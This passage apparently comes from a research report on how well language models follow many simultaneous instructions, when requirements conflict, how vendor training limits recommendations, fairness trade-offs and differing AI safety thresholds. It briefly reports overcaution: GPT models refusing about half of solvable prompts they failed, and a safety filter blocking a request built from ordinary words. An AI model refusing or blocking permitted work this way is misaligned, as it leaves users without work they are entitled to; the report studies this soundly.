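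*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a language model must write a business report containing up to 500 given words. A report can always include all the given words, so any omission is the model's failure. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500.

That figure is out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test informally in 2026. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, newer models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000. A report that included 99% of 5,000 words would still lack about 50, and if each word were a different party's hard requirement, about 50 parties would veto the report.

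Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules and measured how often an essay met all of them. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Each figure below comes from 160 essays.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
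|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 0.6% |

A few attempts with 80 rules succeeded, so at least some of those lists could be met. No model succeeded with 120 or 160 rules, and the scores alone don't show whether those lists were impossible or only very hard.

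The kind of instruction matters as much as the number. Models that can fit 500 required words into a long report may still fail 80 rules for a short essay, where every required word uses up part of the word count. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to remove such differences by using instructions that are all of the same kind and can't conflict. Each one tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program computes the correct result. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could handle about 37 instructions while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Even if each instruction applied only once and errors were independent, it would get all 37 right only about 15% of the time.

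Kutomanov describes a test called MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points on average, which confirms that a suitable reply was available all along.

Developers already write lists of requirements long enough to be hard to satisfy in full. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for AI agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. The best model it tested fully followed fewer than 30% of those instructions, according to Kutomanov, though newer models would probably do better.

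### Joint success and the product rule

If a model met each instruction with a fixed probability p, independently of the others, it would meet all n with probability pⁿ, like a policy that faces independent vetoes. Eliav's results don't fit a fixed p. Claude Sonnet 5 met all ten rules in a list 94% of the time, which corresponds to 99.4% for each rule. At that rate it should have met all 40 rules in a longer list 77% of the time, but it did so only 24% of the time. The extra rules were only about single words, so they should have been easier than the average rule in the list of ten. The most likely explanation is that each rule became harder to follow as the list grew.

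Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues tested the product rule directly in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). Their ManyIFEval benchmark gives a model one to ten instructions about things like length, keywords and punctuation. An algorithm selects instructions that are compatible with each other. They tried to predict how often six models would follow all ten instructions.

| Success rates multiplied together | Average error |
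|---|---|
| Each instruction given alone | 34 percentage points |
| Each instruction given with nine others | 2 percentage points |

So multiplying success rates works well, but only if each rate is measured with all the instructions present. The success rate for a single instruction can fall sharply when others are added. In a similar test on computer code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines below a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others.

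A developer can't rely on another language model alone to check replies. In one comparison by Harada and colleagues, 21% of replies met all ten instructions when a program checked them, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, passed 66%.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, extended the test to 15 models and 36 types of instruction, with up to 12 in a prompt. On average, the models followed a given instruction about 72% of the time when it was alone and 41% of the time when it was one of eight. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed all the instructions less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three instructions or fewer.

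Vasileva concluded that failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between two instructions was 0.067. The highest correlations were between instructions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if the number of sentences is wrong, every instruction that depends on it fails.

Yet the models together met all eight instructions 5.7% of the time, whereas independent successes at the average rate of 41% would give only about 0.08%. A correlation of 0.067 between all pairs of instructions would raise that to roughly 0.5%, if success rates varied from prompt to prompt according to a Beta distribution. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from averaging over models of very different quality. If one model met each instruction 95% of the time and fourteen others did so 37% of the time, the average would still be 41%, but the first model alone would bring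 the group's joint success rate to 4.4%. Similarly, a list of policies can survive more vetoes if some of the policies are better for everyone.

Failures are not independent in other tasks either. In a version of the work with images, Vasileva asked ten models to select objects that met several conditions. The correlation between failures was 0.89, because a model that misperceived the scene tended to get all the conditions wrong.

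Repeated attempts help less than they would if each attempt were independent. When three models had five attempts at each prompt, joint success rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas five independent attempts would have added more than 50. A model often repeats the same mistake, so five failures are weak evidence that the requirements conflict.

### When the instructions conflict

Vasileva's preparations for the test give some evidence about how often no response can satisfy every instruction. Before a model received the instructions, a program rejected combinations that it judged impossible to satisfy. It rejected about 32% of random combinations of four instructions and about 98% of combinations of twelve.

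This decline is much faster than a constant loss per instruction. If 68% of combinations survive with four instructions, multiplying at a constant rate would leave 31% with twelve. But suppose that conflicts arise between pairs, and that each pair is compatible with the same probability, independently of the rest. Four instructions form six pairs and twelve form 66, so the share that survives should be

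0.68^(66/6) = 0.68^11 ≈ 1.4%

The program actually accepted about 1.9%. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of instructions, so a few flat demands can conflict even when there are many design choices. On this estimate, about half of all combinations of five instructions would fail.

These percentages don't apply to veto holders. Many of the instructions concern the form of a text, such as its number of sentences or the order of their lengths, and they often set conflicting requirements for the same few features. Vasileva also left out candidate instructions that would have restricted too many features at once, so instructions chosen less carefully might have conflicted even more often.

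She then gave the models 444 prompts that provably had no solution, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model satisfied any of them, but the models broke some instructions much more often than others. When a required word contained a banned letter, they included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. When one instruction banned digits and another required numbers with a given sum, they obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and never produced the sum. A developer who puts two parties' incompatible requirements into one prompt may therefore favour the same party every time without having decided to.

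Nor does a refusal reliably indicate a conflict. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed.

A conflict can also come from a party missing from the list of veto holders. When Arize asked Claude Opus 4.7 to use thousands of ordinary words in a report, Anthropic's safety filter often blocked the request, apparently because some combinations of words looked dangerous. Arize had to remove words before the test could continue, even though the written instructions were compatible with each other.

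### Principles that pull apart

The instructions in these tests are artificial, but developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for conflicts within these specifications. They used language models to generate requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as respect for a user's choices and protection from harm. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and treated a wide spread of scores as disagreement.

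The researchers found more than 70,000 requests with significant disagreement. Disagreement was also a good indicator of problems in the specifications. Cases where all five of the OpenAI models tested violated OpenAI's own specification were several times more common among these requests. The researchers read examples and found some principles that contradicted each other and others that were too vague to settle the case.

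The 70,000 requests don't necessarily have empty safe sets, because two models can give different answers that both comply, and five models from one company can all break a rule that a better model would follow. The researchers also designed the requests to force a trade-off, so the results don't measure how often ordinary requests make it impossible to follow every principle.

### Recommendations that a customer can't obtain

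Even if every veto holder would accept a policy, a hospital may be unable to get a commercial model to follow it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) defines its title term as the range of recommendations a customer can get from a model by changing prompts and workflows, but not the model itself. For example, if the hospital must allocate scarce treatment by clinical criteria, the vendor's training against discrimination might keep the model from recommending that allocation.

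Park represents the limit as a budget for how far a model's behaviour can move from its default, measured by relative entropy, as in the calculation for quotas. If the model chooses option B with probability p₀ by default, making A equally likely requires a budget of at least

½ ln(½/p₀) + ½ ln(½/(1 − p₀))

This is 0.51 when p₀ is 90% and 1.61 when p₀ is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to reverse.

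The experiment used 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model must recommend either continuing production (A) or halting it (B). In every dilemma, Park expected a vendor's safety training to favour B. Each model answered 50 times without further context, and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure to choose A: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. The table covers only dilemmas in which the model favoured B at first. A reversal means the model chose A more than half the time under pressure.

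| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured B | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama models are the best comparison, because they differ only in their later training. That training taught both instruction-following and the vendor's values, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the values. The model without it was also nearly indifferent, choosing B 58% of the time on average in its ten dilemmas, and a small influence could reverse that preference.

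How often the models reversed their recommendations depended on the subject. Neither commercial model reversed any recommendation about physical safety or honesty. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation 78% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 11% of the time. A hospital's choice of vendor could therefore determine which policies the hospital can use.

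Training can also change whose interests a model puts first. Park asked both Llama models to rank five groups in eight business decisions. The untrained model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The trained model put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

Park's experiment tested only three short prompts. A longer prompt might have produced a reversal where these did not, so the true feasible sets may be larger. The study also can't show whether veto holders would accept either option.

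### Exact fairness and approximate fairness

Mathematicians have proved that some rules about statistical fairness conflict, but allowing a small tolerance can remove the conflict. Suppose the hospital uses an AI system to flag patients who need urgent care, and three veto holders each want it to treat two groups of patients equally. One wants it to flag the same share of urgent patients in both groups. Another wants the same share of flagged patients to be urgent in both groups. The third wants it to flag the same share of non-urgent patients in both groups.

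| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need urgent care | 20% | 25% |
| Urgent patients whom the system flags | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged patients who are urgent | 80% | 80% |
| Non-urgent patients whom the system flags | 5% | 6.7% |

In both groups, there is one false alarm for every four correct flags. Group 2 has more urgent patients, so it has more correct flags and therefore more false alarms. It also has fewer non-urgent patients, so its false-alarm rate must be higher. Alexandra Chouldechova, and independently Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, published proofs of such conflicts in 2016. When the groups have different shares of urgent patients, no useful system that sometimes raises false alarms can satisfy all three veto holders exactly.

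If each of them accepts a difference of up to two percentage points, the system in the table satisfies them all. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues slightly relaxed fairness criteria that cannot all be met exactly, proved that many models can then satisfy them together, and found such models for five real datasets.

Tolerance helps less when the groups differ more. If half of group 2 needed urgent care, the same system would raise false alarms for 20% of that group's non-urgent patients, compared with 5% in group 1. Allowing five-point differences in the other two rates, while keeping both near 80%, would only narrow that gap to about ten points. The hospital would need a more accurate system or a larger tolerance.

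It is worth asking whether veto holders require equality or only a small enough difference. If the requirement comes from a law that allows no tolerance, the answer may already be settled.

### Safety thresholds in different units

AI companies' own safety frameworks state their limits in such different forms that it is hard to tell whether they conflict. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the capabilities at which three companies promise stronger safeguards. For cyberattacks, they found the following:

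| Company and document | What triggers the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on defended targets |

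A model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns the harm that results. The frameworks also differ in what they cover. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of twelve published safety policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

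The companies' acceptable sets may still overlap despite these differences. Each framework governs the company's own models, and no company can use its thresholds to veto another company's models. A regulator that wanted every model to meet all the thresholds would first have to express them on a common scale.

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on expected harm. They multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, subtract the harm expected without AI, and adjust for how widely the model is available. Suppose a model would add $4 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it online, but $400 million if only approved customers could. An annual ceiling of $1 billion would allow the restricted release but not the public one. A threshold based only on capability would treat both releases alike.

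If all the ceilings were on a common scale, only the strictest would matter, but the scale is still uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber calculation as illustrative, and their starting estimate of current worldwide damage from cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.
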